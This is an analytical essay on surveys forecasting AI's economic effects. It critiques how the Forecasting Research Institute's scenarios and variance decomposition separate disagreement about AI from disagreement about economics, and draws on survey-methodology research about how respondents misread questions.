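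Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who answered the economic survey, wrote about it in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. McCluskey had no record of those answers, so the post gives McCluskey's February 2026 answers to equivalent LEAP questions, which were a 49% chance of rapid progress, 48% for moderate and 3% for slow. McCluskey's unconditional forecast was growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10% chance of less than 11% and a 10% chance of more than 85%. At 32% a year, the economy would be about 260 times larger after those twenty years. The median superforecaster in the economic survey expected 2.5% a year for the late 2040s.

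McCluskey expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. The scenario changed the expected date by only a couple of years, which makes little difference by 2050. McCluskey concluded that this interpretation was probably "a fairly poor match for what FRI aimed to produce".

Assuming that AI progress continues after 2030 is consistent with the scenarios, though FRI may not have intended it. Nothing in them requires progress to stop then, and a conditional forecast should include whatever the respondent expects to happen next. But under this reading, the scenarios differ less in what they imply for later years. Someone like McCluskey would give similar growth forecasts for 2050 in the moderate and rapid scenarios because AI transforms the economy in both. Someone who thinks that AI has little effect on growth would also give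 similar forecasts, so a small gap between scenarios doesn't show which view a respondent holds.

McCluskey suspected that many other respondents let AI improve rapidly until 2030 and then assumed that it "halts just in time" to spare them from making unusual forecasts. The economists' median forecasts fit this suspicion, with growth almost the same in the late 2040s as in the late 2020s. The AI experts' forecast rose from 3.7% to 5.3%, so a halt in AI progress explains their answers less well. Economists also expected people to use generative AI in 62% of working hours in 2050 under rapid progress, up from 24% in 2030, but its use could keep spreading even if AI had stopped improving.

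Another possible explanation is the period the question covers. One economist wrote that AI would add most to growth while industries were adopting it, and much less once they had all done so. If adoption were complete by 2045, growth from 2045 to 2050 would be unremarkable even after a large boom. Ten years of 10% annual growth would make the economy about 84% larger than ten years of 3.5% growth would, but a forecast of growth in the late 2040s would not include that earlier gain.

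The survey didn't ask economists about growth in the 2030s, so Karger and colleagues had to fill in those years themselves to estimate the size of the economy in 2050. They drew a straight line between the growth rates for the late 2020s and the late 2040s, which gave $54.7 trillion with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. This assumes no boom in between, which may be what most economists had in mind.

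Some respondents doubted that the outcome they were forecasting would still make sense, so they had to assume how the economy would be measured as well as how it would develop. Karger and colleagues report that, among those with the highest growth forecasts for 2030, some questioned whether US GDP would include an economy expanding into space, and others thought the United States might no longer exist. Another economist entered growth of 20% for a "material utopia" but admitted that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

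### Can capability and adoption be forecast separately?

FRI's scenarios fix AI capability and leave respondents to forecast adoption. This division can work even if capable AI speeds up its own adoption, because respondents can assume the capability and then forecast the adoption that would follow. Economists did this to some extent. Their median forecast was that in 2030 people would use generative AI in 8% of working hours if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid.

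McCluskey objects that respondents didn't take the idea far enough. People may use better AI more because it is more useful, but still need years to reorganise their companies around it. McCluskey expects AI to remove much of that delay by starting new companies, staffed mostly by AI, that make the old ones obsolete. These companies would have little trouble hiring. McCluskey thinks separating capability from adoption may be appropriate for the next few years but is wrong for forecasts more than ten years ahead.

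The economists had serious reasons for expecting slow adoption. Many pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Some noted that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build, and that businesses need time to integrate new tools. Others expected an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars or political instability to slow growth. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which none has done. One forecaster thought that rapid progress could raise growth greatly, but that "the same world can feature large transitional frictions" such as costly retooling and unreliable AI in complex work.

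The historical comparisons are the weakest of these reasons if the rapid scenario holds. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to reorganise production around electric motors. The AI in this scenario can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive, so it could plan much of its own introduction. Respondents who apply the delays of electrification without adjusting them are not fully assuming the condition.

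The other obstacles depend less on what AI can do. A company run by AI still needs electricity, premises, permits and customers. Robots could build power plants faster, but somebody has to build the robots first, and McCluskey also expects something like the speed of robot production to limit growth. A government can forbid an AI system from practising medicine however good it is. So a respondent can accept everything in the rapid scenario and still have good reasons to forecast slow adoption, at least for several years.

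Forecasters seem to take companies with hardly any staff seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in the LEAP survey gave a 50% chance that, by the end of 2032, three companies with at most five full-time employees each would have reported valuations of $10 billion or more. The median superforecaster gave the same chance by the end of 2033. Three such companies would be a tiny part of the economy, and investors can value a company highly before it produces much. But the forecasts suggest that respondents had at least considered the kind of company on which McCluskey's argument depends.

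The economic survey measured adoption by the hours of human work that AI assists, so the hours in a job that AI takes over completely aren't counted. Superforecasters expected people to use AI in only 33% of working hours in 2050 with rapid progress, about half the economists' figure, yet they forecast slightly higher growth. Some of them may have pictured less adoption and others more complete automation, since either could lead to a low percentage.

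Adoption can also affect capability. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a larger economy pays for more computing power and data, which in turn make AI more capable. This effect has little time to change a forecast for 2030, so FRI's division is reasonable for that year. By 2050, however, AI adoption in the 2030s will have helped fund the AI of the 2040s. A respondent who holds capability at its 2030 level until 2050 must assume that the funding stops or that it produces no further progress.

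## Can different readings be told apart from different beliefs?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to economic growth over the next decade range from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters would mostly agree about the effects of any given AI system, and their numbers differ because they expect different systems. Karger and colleagues quote this claim and conclude the opposite from their survey of economists. But their conclusion depends on economists picturing similar AI within each scenario. If economists interpret the "rapid" scenario differently, some of their apparent disagreement about the economy comes from those different interpretations.

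The published forecasts give Cunningham's claim some support. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen of them with their assumptions. Daron Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years. A model by Korinek and Suh produces growth of 18% a year and assumes full automation within twenty years. Because these assumptions differ, one person could accept the economics of both.

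Other entries fit the claim less well. Aghion and Bunel put their own estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Some of these estimates describe AI, such as the share of tasks it could help with, while others describe the economy, such as the share that firms could automate at a profit. Also, not every number on the list is somebody's belief. Ege Erdil, who led the work on the model that produces 30% growth, doesn't personally expect such growth in the US over the next ten years.

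A survey can in principle do better than a list of models, because it can ask everyone about the same AI.

### What economists expect in each scenario

The table gives the median economist's forecast of annual US growth, with the range covering the middle half of economists in brackets.

| Forecast | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 2.5% (2.0–3.0) | 2.5% (2.0–3.0) |
| Slow | 2.0% (1.5–2.2) | 2.0% (1.6–2.5) |
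| Moderate | 2.6% (2.2–3.0) | 2.8% (2.2–3.3) |
| Rapid | 3.3% (2.9–4.5) | 3.5% (3.0–4.5) |

For the late 2020s, the median forecast is 1.3 points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Economists also disagree more in the rapid scenario, where the middle half of forecasts spans 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 in the moderate scenario.

Individual economists are less certain than these ranges suggest. For the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues also asked for a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The median low and high figures were 1.0% and 4.0% for the unconditional forecast, and 1.2% and 5.5% for the rapid scenario. About two thirds of the rapid range lies inside the unconditional one, so an economist who learned that AI progress would be rapid would still be quite uncertain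 about growth.

### How the variance decomposition works

Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to find out what the economists disagree about. This method splits the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, into parts with different causes.

They first fitted a bell curve to each economist's low, middle and high growth figures. They had these figures only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, so they merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one. They then calculated what each economist must believe about the merged scenario for the other answers to be consistent.

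Next, they pooled the curves, which amounts to choosing a scenario at random according to the economists' average probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve. Within the rapid scenario, an economist who gave it a 20% chance is twice as likely to be chosen as one who gave it 10%. The variance of the growth rates drawn this way is the total to be explained.

The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary forecasters:

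| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow or moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Both are also uncertain about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 if it isn't. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Variance between scenarios.** The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Weighted by the forecasters' probabilities, mean growth is 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% if it isn't, a gap of 5.36 points. This gap produces a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.39.
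2. **Variance within scenarios.** The forecasters' own uncertainty about growth contributes 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47. Their different growth forecasts for the same scenario contribute another 0.19.
3. **Splitting the variance between scenarios.** Some of the 5.39 is there because A and B give different probabilities. These lie 15 points either side of their average, which contributes 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65. The other 4.74 is there because neither forecaster knows which scenario will happen.

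The total is 6.05. The next table gives each part as a share of the total, with the results for real economists beside it.

| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, growth in 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
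| Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress | 11% | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues set aside the two rows about uncertainty, since uncertainty isn't disagreement, and compare economists' disagreement about growth within a scenario (16.1%) with their disagreement about the chance of rapid progress (0.3%). By this measure, the first is over fifty times as large. The other outcomes show the same pattern. For labour force participation in 2050, the figures are 39.7% and 0.2%.

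Readers can easily take the wrong number from this table. A thread quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes the entire 5.2% between scenarios to "disagreement about AI capabilities themselves", but nearly all of it is economists' own uncertainty. Making the same mistake with A and B would raise their apparent disagreement about AI from 11% to 89%.

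### How much disagreement about AI could the method find?

The 0.3% is the variance of the economists' probabilities multiplied by the square of the growth gap between scenarios. Both factors were small. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%, and the published shares imply a gap of only about one point between mean growth with and without rapid progress.

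Even much stronger disagreement about AI progress would not have changed the result. Suppose 14% of economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it wouldn't happen. With the same growth gap between scenarios, all the variance between scenarios would count as disagreement, but it would still be only about 5% of the total, compared with 16.1% for disagreement within scenarios. The share is small because economists expected rapid AI progress to add only about a percentage point to growth.

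The finding may therefore not apply to people who expect more from AI. If the gap were 15 points, roughly what Korinek and Suh's model implies for full automation, the same spread of probabilities would produce a variance of about 1.6, compared with a total variance of 2.2 in the survey. So Cunningham's view could hold for the people who write and debate such models but not for the economists who took the survey. Karger and colleagues also capped the tails of the growth distributions at 10%, which leaves little room for forecasts of 18%.

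In February 2026, the median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the economic survey, yet the median unconditional growth forecast for the late 2020s was 2.5% in both. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten percentage points should raise the unconditional forecast by only 0.1 points. That difference is easy to miss when many people round to the nearest half point.

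The decomposition also leaves out some disagreement about AI because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. An economist who is nearly sure of slow progress and one who is nearly sure of moderate progress appear to agree about AI if both give rapid progress the same chance. Economists disagreed most about the split between slow and moderate progress, and the middle half gave the slow scenario anything from 17% to 60%. Suppose one economist gives slow progress 17% and another gives it 60%, but both give rapid progress 14% and expect growth of 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. In the merged scenario, the first expects growth of about 2.5% and the second about 2.2%. The method counts this as disagreement about the economy, although they disagree only about AI. If the sample consisted of equal numbers of such economists, the error would be about 1% of the total variance,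 which is several times the 0.3% the paper attributes to disagreement about AI but still far below 16.1%.

The survey's design may also have made respondents' probabilities more alike. Respondents saw LEAP's averages before giving their own figures, and they were asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. Someone who is sure how AI will develop but unsure how the panel would judge it will give a less extreme probability.

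### Answers that could not be combined

Some economists gave inconsistent answers that made the calculation impossible. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and their forecast has a variance of 4 in that scenario but only 1 unconditionally. The rapid scenario alone then contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the unconditional variance, which is more than the total, so the variance in the merged scenario would have to be negative.

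Karger and colleagues removed such cases. They report that 11% to 21% of economists' distributions were incoherent, depending on the question and year. But their breakdown by question has lower figures, from 6% to 16%, with 7% for growth in 2030. They note that the incoherence may come from the fitted curve rather than the economist's beliefs, since a bell curve fits a lopsided forecast poorly.

Removing these answers probably favours the paper's conclusion slightly. Economists are more likely to fail the test if they think rapid progress is fairly likely and expect it to make growth very different or very uncertain, which means the scenario matters a great deal to their forecasts. The effect on the result for growth in 2030 is unlikely to be large, because only 7% of those distributions were removed. It could be larger for other groups, such as the general public, whose answers failed the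 same test 38% of the time.

### Two unknowns in one forecast

A more basic difficulty is that a growth forecast for the rapid scenario combines what a respondent thinks the scenario contains with what they think it would do. Let *c* stand for a capability profile, such as "excellent at cognitive work, with clumsy robots". Forecaster *i*'s expected growth in scenario *S* is then:

E_i[growth | *S*] = sum over all profiles *c* of g_i(*c*) × p_i(*c* | *S*)

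The survey collects only this sum. Here g_i(*c*) is the growth the forecaster expects if AI has profile *c*, which is their economic belief, and p_i(*c* | *S*) is the probability they give that profile when told to assume scenario *S*.

Suppose two economists agree completely about the economy. Both expect growth of 3% if AI excels at cognitive work only, and 6% if capable robots come too. They read the rapid scenario differently, though, and one gives the fuller profile an 80% chance while the other gives it 20%:

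- 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4%
- 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6%

The decomposition would treat this difference of 1.8 points as disagreement about the economy. Two economists who both gave the fuller profile a 50% chance would also forecast 5.4% and 3.6% if one expected growth of 4.4% without robots and 6.4% with them, and the other expected 2.6% and 4.6%. The decomposition would treat their difference the same way, but their disagreement would be entirely about the economy.

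The probability p_i(*c* | *S*) depends on how the respondent interprets the description and what they believe about AI. Suppose two economists both think that the cognitive-only profile and the fuller one are equally likely to arrive by 2030. If one counts either profile as rapid progress and the other requires robots, the first gives the fuller profile 50% and the second gives it 100%, because they read the description differently. But two economists who both count either profile as rapid can still give different figures, because one of them thinks robotics is advancing faster.

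Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may assume different profiles, which would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They add that the categories are coarse. Of two people who interpret the scenarios identically, one may expect AI to far exceed the threshold for rapid progress while the other expects AI to only just reach it.

### What would overturn the result?

Suppose that part of the 16.1%, call it *x*, reflects different beliefs about AI instead of different beliefs about the economy. Disagreement about AI then catches up when:

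0.3 + *x* = 16.1 − *x*

This gives *x* = 7.9, about half of the 16.1%. Including the disagreement over slow and moderate progress, which is about 1%, hardly changes the answer.

The threshold is much higher if the economists interpreted words differently. A misunderstanding is not a disagreement about AI, so it should be subtracted from the economic side and not added to the other side. The economic side would then have to shrink from 16.1% to 0.3%, so misunderstandings would have to explain 98% of it. Even if they explain too little to make Cunningham right, they could still make the published figure badly wrong.

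Much of the 16.1% comes from scenarios with less capable AI. The rapid scenario contributes 5.6 points and the merged slow and moderate scenario 10.5. Even if economists' entire disagreement about growth in the rapid scenario came from different beliefs about AI, the share from disagreement about AI would rise only to 5.9%, and the share from disagreement about economics would still be 10.5%. Moving one more point to account for disagreement over slow and moderate progress would make the shares 6.9% and 9.5%. Disagreement about AI would become the larger share only if economists also assumed fairly different AI within the slow and moderate scenarios. This is possible, because "slow" covers everything from stagnation to a system that does half of all day-long software jobs, but such differences seem unlikely to affect growth much by 2030.

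Different readings matter more when the disputed capability has a larger effect on growth. In the example, robots add three points to growth, and half the economists put the chance of robots at 80% and half at 20%. Their forecasts are then 5.4% and 3.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The published shares imply almost exactly this much disagreement in the rapid scenario, so the split over robots could account for all of it. If robots add only one point, the same split accounts for about a tenth of the variance. One point is more plausible for most of this sample, because the median economist expected growth of 3.3% in the rapid scenario, robots included.

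For growth in the late 2020s, the finding that economists disagree more about the economy than about AI is probably right. But Karger and colleagues also say that the disagreement is about the effects of "highly capable AI systems". The decomposition doesn't establish this, because it uses total growth rather than the amount that AI adds. Suppose one economist forecasts 2%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios, and another, who expects lower immigration, forecasts half a percentage point less in each. They agree about how much AI adds to growth, but all their disagreement counts towards the 16.1%. Karger and colleagues could remove this effect with data they already have, by subtracting each respondent's slow forecast from their rapid one and decomposing the difference.

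The case is weaker for 2050, long after the scenarios end. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 11.6% of the variance in forecasts of labour force participation for 2030 and 39.7% for 2050. Economists may disagree more about the distant future of work, but they may also be imagining different AI progress in the twenty years after 2030. McCluskey, writing on Bayesian Investor, suspects that differing assumptions about AI explain little of the disagreement about early 2030 but much of it for more distant years.

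### Can the rationales settle it?

Karger and colleagues give two reasons, both drawn from the written rationales, for thinking that different readings had a limited effect. First, respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same direction, towards faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. Second, the considerations economists mentioned most, such as past growth rates, slow adoption and an ageing population, seem to reflect views about economies and institutions more than about a particular AI system.

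A shared departure limits the differences between economists, but it can still affect the decomposition. If everyone assumes the robots are less capable than the scenario describes, everyone forecasts less growth in the rapid scenario. This shrinks the gap between scenarios and makes disagreement about the chance of rapid progress look less important than it is. The contribution of that disagreement depends on the square of the gap, so if economists had assumed more capable robots and the gap had been two points instead of one, the 0.3% would have been about four times as large relative to the other parts. That still wouldn't overturn the result.

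The second reason is weaker. In the growth question, respondents predict what would follow from a given AI scenario, so they naturally write about economics. Few would use their rationales to repeat what the robots can do.

Some of the economic reasons may also contain assumptions about capability. Many respondents wrote that AI would spread slowly through 2030, especially in robotics. This could mean that excellent robots exist but few companies have bought them, or that the robots aren't yet good enough to be worth buying. The first is a forecast about adoption and the second changes the scenario, but respondents could describe either as "slow diffusion" in their rationales.

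The most optimistic forecasters raise the same problem. Karger and colleagues report in their summary of the survey that the fifth of respondents with the highest unconditional growth forecasts for 2030 tended to write about breakthroughs in science and technology that would raise productivity to unprecedented levels. These respondents may have had the same AI in mind as everyone else and expected the economy to respond faster, or they may have pictured AI that was much better at science.

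Coding the rationales for how respondents interpreted the scenarios could provide stronger evidence. Karger and colleagues used one AI model to extract the main reasons from the rationales and another to tag each occurrence, and people checked the list of reasons. The same procedure could record which capabilities each respondent described, and researchers could then test whether people who described fuller profiles also forecast higher growth. But many rationales would contain too little detail to code, so those respondents' profiles would remain unknown.

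### What data would separate the two?

Asking about more economic outcomes would not help separate different readings from different beliefs. Suppose the rapid scenario allows only two profiles, cognitive AI with and without capable robots. A respondent's growth forecast then depends on three unknowns: the growth they expect with robots, the growth they expect without them, and the chance they give to robots. Adding a question about wages provides one more answer but introduces two more unknowns, the wages the respondent expects under each profile.

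The survey instead has to ask about the profiles themselves:

- If progress is rapid, what is the chance that AI has each of these profiles?
- What growth would you expect if AI had exactly this profile?

The answers to the first question give p and the answers to the second give g. The weighted sum should equal the respondent's original forecast for the rapid scenario, which provides a check on both. Researchers could then replace everyone's probabilities with the panel average and see how much disagreement remains. In the example, the two economists' forecasts would both become 4.5%, leaving no disagreement. If they had disagreed only about the economy, their forecasts would still differ by 1.8 points.

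Researchers need another kind of answer to tell different readings from different beliefs about AI. They could describe a mix of abilities, such as AI that excels at software and research but controls robots clumsily, and ask whether it would count as rapid progress. They could also ask how likely that mix is by 2030, without assuming any scenario. Respondents who disagree about whether it counts are reading the definition differently, while those who agree that it counts but give it different probabilities disagree about AI.

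The existing survey allows a partial test because it asked economists to divide 100 points among domains by how much each matters for the economy. If an economist gave robotics very few points, their growth forecast probably doesn't depend much on how they pictured the robots. Karger and colleagues could test their own assumption by checking whether economists who gave robotics many points disagree more about growth in the rapid scenario than those who gave it few. A large difference would suggest that readings of the robotics paragraph matter, though it could also mean that the economic effects of robots are harder to predict.

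## How can a survey find out what respondents understood?

Most people who misunderstand a survey question don't notice, so researchers can't rely on them to report it. The evidence comes from surveys about housing, shopping and smoking, whose questions use much plainer words than AI scenarios do.

### Misreading plain words

In *How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, Conrad and Schober compared two ways of interviewing people by telephone. Interviewers from the US Census Bureau asked twelve questions from government surveys. Respondents answered about fictional households instead of their own, so every question had a known correct answer.

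Half of the cases were easy and half were awkward. When asked how many half bathrooms a house had, some respondents saw a floor plan with a toilet and a sink in one small room, while others saw a plan where that room had only one fixture. The official definition requires two fixtures, so the second room doesn't count, but few people know that. In standardised interviews, the interviewer could only repeat the question or ask for the respondent's own interpretation, while in flexible interviews they could explain the definition in any words that seemed likely to help.

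| Type of interview | Correct answers, easy cases | Correct answers, awkward cases | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 97% | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| Flexible | 98% | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

The agencies had pretested all twelve questions. The wording worked almost perfectly in easy cases but failed nearly three-quarters of the time in awkward ones.

Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, tested whether awkward cases are rare outside a laboratory. They interviewed 227 Americans twice, about a week apart, with the same ten questions about their own homes and purchases. The first interview was always standardised. For about half the respondents, the second interviewer could explain what the questions meant. These respondents changed 22% of their answers, compared with 11% for those who had two standardised interviews.

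Respondents who reported a purchase had to list what they bought. In the standardised interviews, 57% of the listed items fitted the official definitions, compared with 95% when interviewers could explain the questions. For example, the question about moving expenses covered only professional movers, but many people counted a rented truck or their own petrol and hotel bills.

In the interviews that Conrad and Schober transcribed, respondents who could get an explanation asked for one on only 6 of 165 questions, so nearly all the clarification came from interviewers who offered it unprompted. These respondents had been told that official definitions might differ from their own ideas, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*,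 tested conversational interviewing in a national face-to-face survey and found better answers with little increase in differences between interviewers. This is evidence against the common worry that interviewers with more freedom will each push answers in their own direction.

People may not ask what a common word means because they assume that everyone understands it as they do. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants who saw a question twice gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. Participants usually guessed that about two thirds of the others would agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did. Judging which animals are alike differs from applying a definition, but this overconfidence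 would explain why people don't ask what a survey means by "furniture".

Online surveys let people look up a definition without the embarrassment of asking, but many still don't. Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* describes an experiment in which respondents could click on a word to see its definition. Those who were told to click to be sure they understood correctly did so in 83% of awkward cases, compared with 23% for those who were told only that definitions were available. A link to the full scenario text would probably attract few readers unless they were told why they needed it.

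### When a misreading changes the answer

Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad studied whether misreadings matter, using questions about smoking from a US government survey. Their design had three stages:

1. 125 people answered the questions by telephone.
2. They completed a multiple-choice questionnaire about what they had taken the words to mean.
3. They answered the original questions again, this time with the official definitions printed beside them.

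The second stage measures how people read the questions, and the third measures whether reading them differently would have changed their answers. According to Conrad and Schober's summary, respondents differed from the survey designers on at least one feature of a definition more than 59% of the time. When they did, their answers were unreliable 45% of the time. So in roughly a quarter of cases (0.59 × 0.45 = 0.27), respondents both misread the definition and changed their answer. Many other misreadings didn't affect the answer. For example, someone who wrongly thinks pipes count as cigarettes will still answer correctly if they have never smoked a pipe.

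Some of the harmful misreadings involved a question that seems clear, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Some people counted cigars or marijuana. Others left out cigarettes that they hadn't bought themselves or had only taken a puff from. Because the survey uses this question to decide who counts as a smoker, these differences sent 10% of respondents to the wrong later questions. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, a paper based on 131 interviews about tobacco, similarly reports that 12% of respondents changed their answer once they had a definition. It also reports that some attempts to clarify a term during an interview failed, and some seemed to make understanding worse.

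Respondents to an AI survey at least have the definition in front of them. But definitions help most with cases that are hard to classify, and almost every plausible future for AI is hard to classify because progress is uneven. *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors* distinguishes two problems. People may have a different concept from the one the survey intends, or they may have the right concept and still struggle with an instance that only partly fits it. A respondent who knows exactly what FRI means by rapid progress can still be unsure whether excellent software combined with clumsy robots counts.

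### Interviews before the survey starts

In a cognitive interview, a researcher watches a test respondent answer a draft question to find out how they understood it. The respondent may think aloud while answering or restate the question in their own words afterwards.

Asking respondents to restate a question is a simple way to catch a particularly damaging mistake, answering an easier question instead. In *Cognitive interviewing to improve women's empowerment questions in surveys*, 72% of participants could restate all the key questions without changing the meaning. Some of the others heard "Who decides how much you can rest if you are ill?" as "How long will you rest?", which leaves out who decides. LEAP respondents would have made the same kind of mistake if they gave their own view of AI when FRI had asked about the panel's votes. Having a dozen people restate the question aloud might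 well have exposed it.

Thinking aloud is better at finding vague words. *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, a study of questions about habits, found roughly 150 problems, 64 of which were departures from the intended meaning. One participant, asked whether they drank "frequently," objected, "That's relative." Respondents could raise the same objection to the slow scenario's claim that AI will "rarely" solve difficult problems in new ways.

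The interviewer has to avoid suggesting the answer. An experiment by Conrad and colleagues, in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews*, suggests that directive probes encourage people to agree with whatever the interviewer proposes, especially if they are younger or less educated. A respondent who had forgotten about the robots may well say yes to a directive probe such as "Did you include robots?" Asking "What did you picture AI being able to do?" doesn't remind them of the robots, so their answer can show that they forgot.

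AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud, and has since kept nearly all the wording identical from year to year so that it can measure changes in opinion. This is reasonable, but it limits what pretesting can do, because rewording a question that a later wave shows was misread would break the comparison with earlier years. The same words can also come to mean something different to respondents. "Unaided machines" probably brought something different to mind in 2016, before chatbots worked well, than it did in 2024.

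Cognitive interviews also involve few people, so they can show that a misreading exists but not whether 5% or 50% of the eventual sample will share it. Someone who has to explain every step to a researcher probably reads more carefully than a panellist who has already answered several questions.

### Probes and comprehension checks during the survey

A written probe is an interviewer's question included in the survey itself. Right after the growth forecast, respondents might see the question "In the world you were imagining, what could robots do, and what could they not do?" Researchers can then learn how common each interpretation is among the people whose forecasts they will publish, and compare each person's interpretation with their forecast.

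The main weakness of a probe is that it can prompt respondents to form an interpretation they didn't have when they made the forecast. A respondent who never thought about robots will write a sensible sentence about them when asked. Offering "I didn't think about this" as an acceptable answer reduces the problem. The probe should also come after the forecast, because asking about robots first would remind everyone to consider them. It could still affect later forecasts in the same survey, so researchers might show it to a random part of the sample and check whether that group's later forecasts differ from the rest.

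A survey can test understanding with comprehension checks, which are questions with a right answer. For example, FRI tells respondents that its scenarios describe AI's capabilities, not its adoption. One question could easily check whether they understood this: "AI diagnoses illness better than any doctor, but the law forbids hospitals to use it. Can this still be rapid progress?" The right answer is yes, and anyone who says no has missed a rule that affects every economic forecast in the survey.

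A comprehension check works only where the text has a definite meaning, and trying to write one is a good way to find out whether it does. For example, nobody could write a fair quiz question about FRI's cost limit until FRI had decided whether the limit depends on the human's time or the AI's. Checks also miss assumptions about things the text omits, so a respondent could get every rule right and still have assumed that AI stops improving in 2031.

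The quiz in the economic survey tested what respondents knew about current AI, not how they interpreted the scenarios. FRI also tried out a section on current capabilities in LEAP, but telling people what AI can do today doesn't show what they think "moderate" means. FRI could measure how much this information changes forecasts by showing the section to a random half of the panel, but it would still have to ask respondents separately how they understood the scenarios.

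Researchers also have to decide what to do with people who fail a check. Removing them leaves a sample of careful readers, whose views about AI may differ from those of the people removed. It seems better to show the people who failed the rule, let them revise their forecasts, and keep both versions. The size of the revision measures how much the misreading affected the forecast, as the third stage of the smoking study did.

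Response times can also hint at what respondents understood, and online surveys can record them without any extra effort from respondents. In a study that Conrad and Schober describe, people who answered very quickly or very slowly gained more from an explanation than those in between, presumably because the quick ones were overconfident and the slow ones were confused. FRI could record how long each panellist spends on the scenario page. Someone who spends twenty seconds on several paragraphs has not read them, but someone who spends ten minutes may have taken a break.

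### Why silence in a rationale proves little

AI surveys already have many rationales, which are evidence of what respondents understood. Karger and colleagues used language models to extract and tag the reasons respondents gave, and had people check the list, so that they could report the most common considerations.

Tagging rationales with reasons from a list works well for explaining why economists forecast modest growth, but is much less suited to finding out what they were imagining. The list contains headings such as slow adoption or an ageing population, so two rationales can receive identical tags even if one writer had capable robots in mind and the other didn't. Checking the tags more carefully wouldn't reveal this difference, because they would already be correct.

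The larger problem is that few respondents restate the scenario in their rationales. If someone doesn't mention robots, they may have accepted the robots the scenario describes, imagined less capable ones, or never thought about robots.

Counts of respondents' comments can be misleading. In an invented example, 40 of 100 respondents imagine robots less capable than those in the rapid scenario, and the other 60 picture the robots as described. Respondents who depart from the text have more reason to mention it, so 10 of the 40 do, while only 6 of the 60 mention following the text. Ten of the 16 comments therefore come from respondents who departed from the text, although only 40% of all respondents did so.

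| What respondents pictured | Mention robots | Don't mention robots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable robots than described | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Robots as described | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Suppose 40 of 100 respondents misread a scenario by picturing weaker robots than it describes. Only 16 respondents mention robots in their rationales, and 10 of those reveal the misreading. A researcher who counts those 10 out of all 100 respondents would conclude that misreading is rare, while one who looks only at the 16 rationales that mention robots would conclude that most people misread the scenario. Of the 84 respondents who don't mention robots, 30 (36%) also misread it, so leaving robots out of a rationale is only weak evidence that a respondent understood the scenario.

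Researchers could code respondents' written rationales for how they interpreted the scenario as well as for their reasons. For each domain, they could record whether the respondent describes AI as the scenario does, as weaker, as stronger, or not at all. Reporting how many respondents fall in the last group would show how much of the sample the evidence covers. Two people should code some of the rationales independently, because a language model may attribute views to respondents that they didn't express, such as a view about robots when they wrote only about factories. Future surveys could more simply ask everyone to describe the AI they imagined in one sentence, separately from their reasons.

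### Inconsistent numbers and a second contact

Researchers can also look for misunderstandings in the forecasts themselves, because an unconditional forecast has to lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts.

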